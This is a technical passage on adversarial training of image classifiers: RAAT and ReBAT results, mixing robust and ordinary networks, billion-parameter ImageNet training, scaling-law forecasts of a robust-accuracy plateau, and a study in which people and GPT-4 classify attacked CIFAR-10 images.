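RAAT improves on standard adversarial training in most of these comparisons, but its lead over Cons-AT with the ResNet-18 is about as large as the variation between runs. The paper's summary of percentage gains is more favourable because it uses the better of the method's two versions for each measure. With the WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, RAAT has the best clean accuracy, but the other version has the best robust accuracy, 52.1%, with a clean accuracy of only 82.8%.

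Wang, Ye and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, a stronger baseline that averages the network's weights during training. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy rose from 82.1% to 82.8% and robust accuracy from 50.7% to 51.7%. These gains are more convincing because both accuracies rose by more than half a point on the same type of network. But they are much smaller than the gains from generated images, and the researchers didn't test whether they would hold with millions of extra images.

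### Mixing an ordinary and a robust network

Another way to reduce the loss of accuracy is to average the probabilities of a robust network and an ordinary one. Suppose the robust network has weight 3/4 and the ordinary network 1/4. Even if an attacker makes the ordinary network completely certain of a wrong class, the mixture is still correct if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than 1/3 throughout the ball. The robust network then gives the correct class a lead of more than 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4, and the ordinary network can reduce that lead by at most 1/4.

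The ordinary network can then correct mistakes on clean images. Suppose the robust network has weight 0.75 and scores "dog" 0.2 above "cat", while the ordinary network has weight 0.25 and scores "cat" 0.98 above "dog". The mixture chooses "cat", because the weighted margins are 0.245 for "cat" and 0.15 for "dog". Mixing therefore works well if the robust network is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images.

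*MixedNUTS* (2024) mixes the two outputs nonlinearly without further training and has 95.2% clean accuracy and 69.7% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Its robust network is a WRN-70-16 trained with 50 million generated images. A single network matching that description has 93.3% clean accuracy and 70.7% robust accuracy on the leaderboard, so the mixture gains 1.9 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.0 point of robust accuracy. Adaptive smoothing, a related method that adds a third network to control the mixture, gains 2.0 points of clean accuracy and loses 2.6 points of robust accuracy.

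Both methods lose little robust accuracy for the clean accuracy they gain, but neither raises both accuracies above those of the robust network. Part of the clean gain may come from data, because the ordinary network is a large ResNet-152 and the leaderboard marks both mixtures as using extra data beyond the generated images. Each mixture also has to run two networks for every image.

### ImageNet

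The usual perturbation limit for ImageNet is 4/255, half that for CIFAR-10, so robust accuracies on the two data sets aren't directly comparable. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a vision transformer with one billion parameters on about 1.3 billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they trained first on small images with a weak attack, then briefly on full-size images with a stronger one. For images without class labels, they trained the network to match a text model's representation of the caption.

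The network reached a robust accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. Although it trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, it also beat the best earlier ℓ∞-trained networks by about 14 points against ℓ2 attacks and 13 against ℓ1 attacks, which limit the sum of all the changes. The record doesn't separate the effects of data and size, because the network was about five times as large as its predecessors and trained on about a thousand times as many images.

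Wang, Li and colleagues separated some of the causes of lower accuracy in a set of smaller tests. They trained a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet's own images and attacked it with 20-step PGD.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size images throughout | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| Small images first, then full-size images with a three-step attack | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| Small images first, then full-size images with a one-step attack | 75.0% | 50.6% |
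| Small images only | 68.5% | 39.3% |

Starting with small images saved about three quarters of the computation but lowered both accuracies by two points or more. Skipping the full-size images altogether lowered them much further. Only changing the strength of the attack in the last stage raised one accuracy while lowering the other. Using three attack steps instead of one raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.0. An ImageNet model can therefore have higher clean and robust accuracy than another trained with a different budget, even though a trade-off remains at any given budget.

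### How far more computation could go

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues asked whether larger networks and more generated images could close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million generated images. They varied image quality by using seven versions of the image generators.

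One of their formulas for the loss on test images is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The other letters are constants fitted to the results, and $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the generated images. As $N$ and $D$ grow, the first two terms approach zero, but $E$ remains.

According to the formula, the best earlier network, a WRN-70-16 with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. Training a network with 79 million parameters on more images, with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6% and kept clean accuracy almost the same. A larger training run produced the WRN-94-16, which has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy.

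The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading graphics processors. The largest run, WRN-94-16, used a little over 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extrapolates to about a billion times more computation.

Extrapolating this far is very uncertain. The formula assumes a fixed floor $E$, and Bartoldson and colleagues need a further estimate to convert the predicted loss into accuracy. Their alternative formula gave a similar floor, but both formulas are based on the same type of network and training method. A better design could change the constants, so the estimate is best read as the computation needed if methods stay as they were in 2024.

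### What people see in the attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues then tested whether the images themselves might cause the plateau. Under AutoAttack, the WRN-94-16 had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model, classified the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then classified the originals.

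The people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Assuming they would also have classified correctly all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.3%.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four participants recognized the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. By this definition, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, which suggests that the attack had produced a recognizable picture of something else. The other invalid images had no clear object. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the people's from 90.5% to 96.5%.

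This is direct evidence that a change of 8/255 can sometimes alter the class that people see, which couldn't be determined from the distances between the original photographs. A network would be over-robust if its prediction stayed the same on images whose class had changed for people.

The attack doesn't account for all of the people's errors. Their accuracy on the original images was roughly 89%, about 25 points higher, but they still misclassified about 300 of the 2,629. Those errors make up about three of the 9.5 points missing from their overall score.

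The number of invalid images also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more often than attacks on ordinary ones. Using a list of invalid images made with the WRN-94-16 may therefore exclude images that would remain recognizable when the same attack targets a weaker network.
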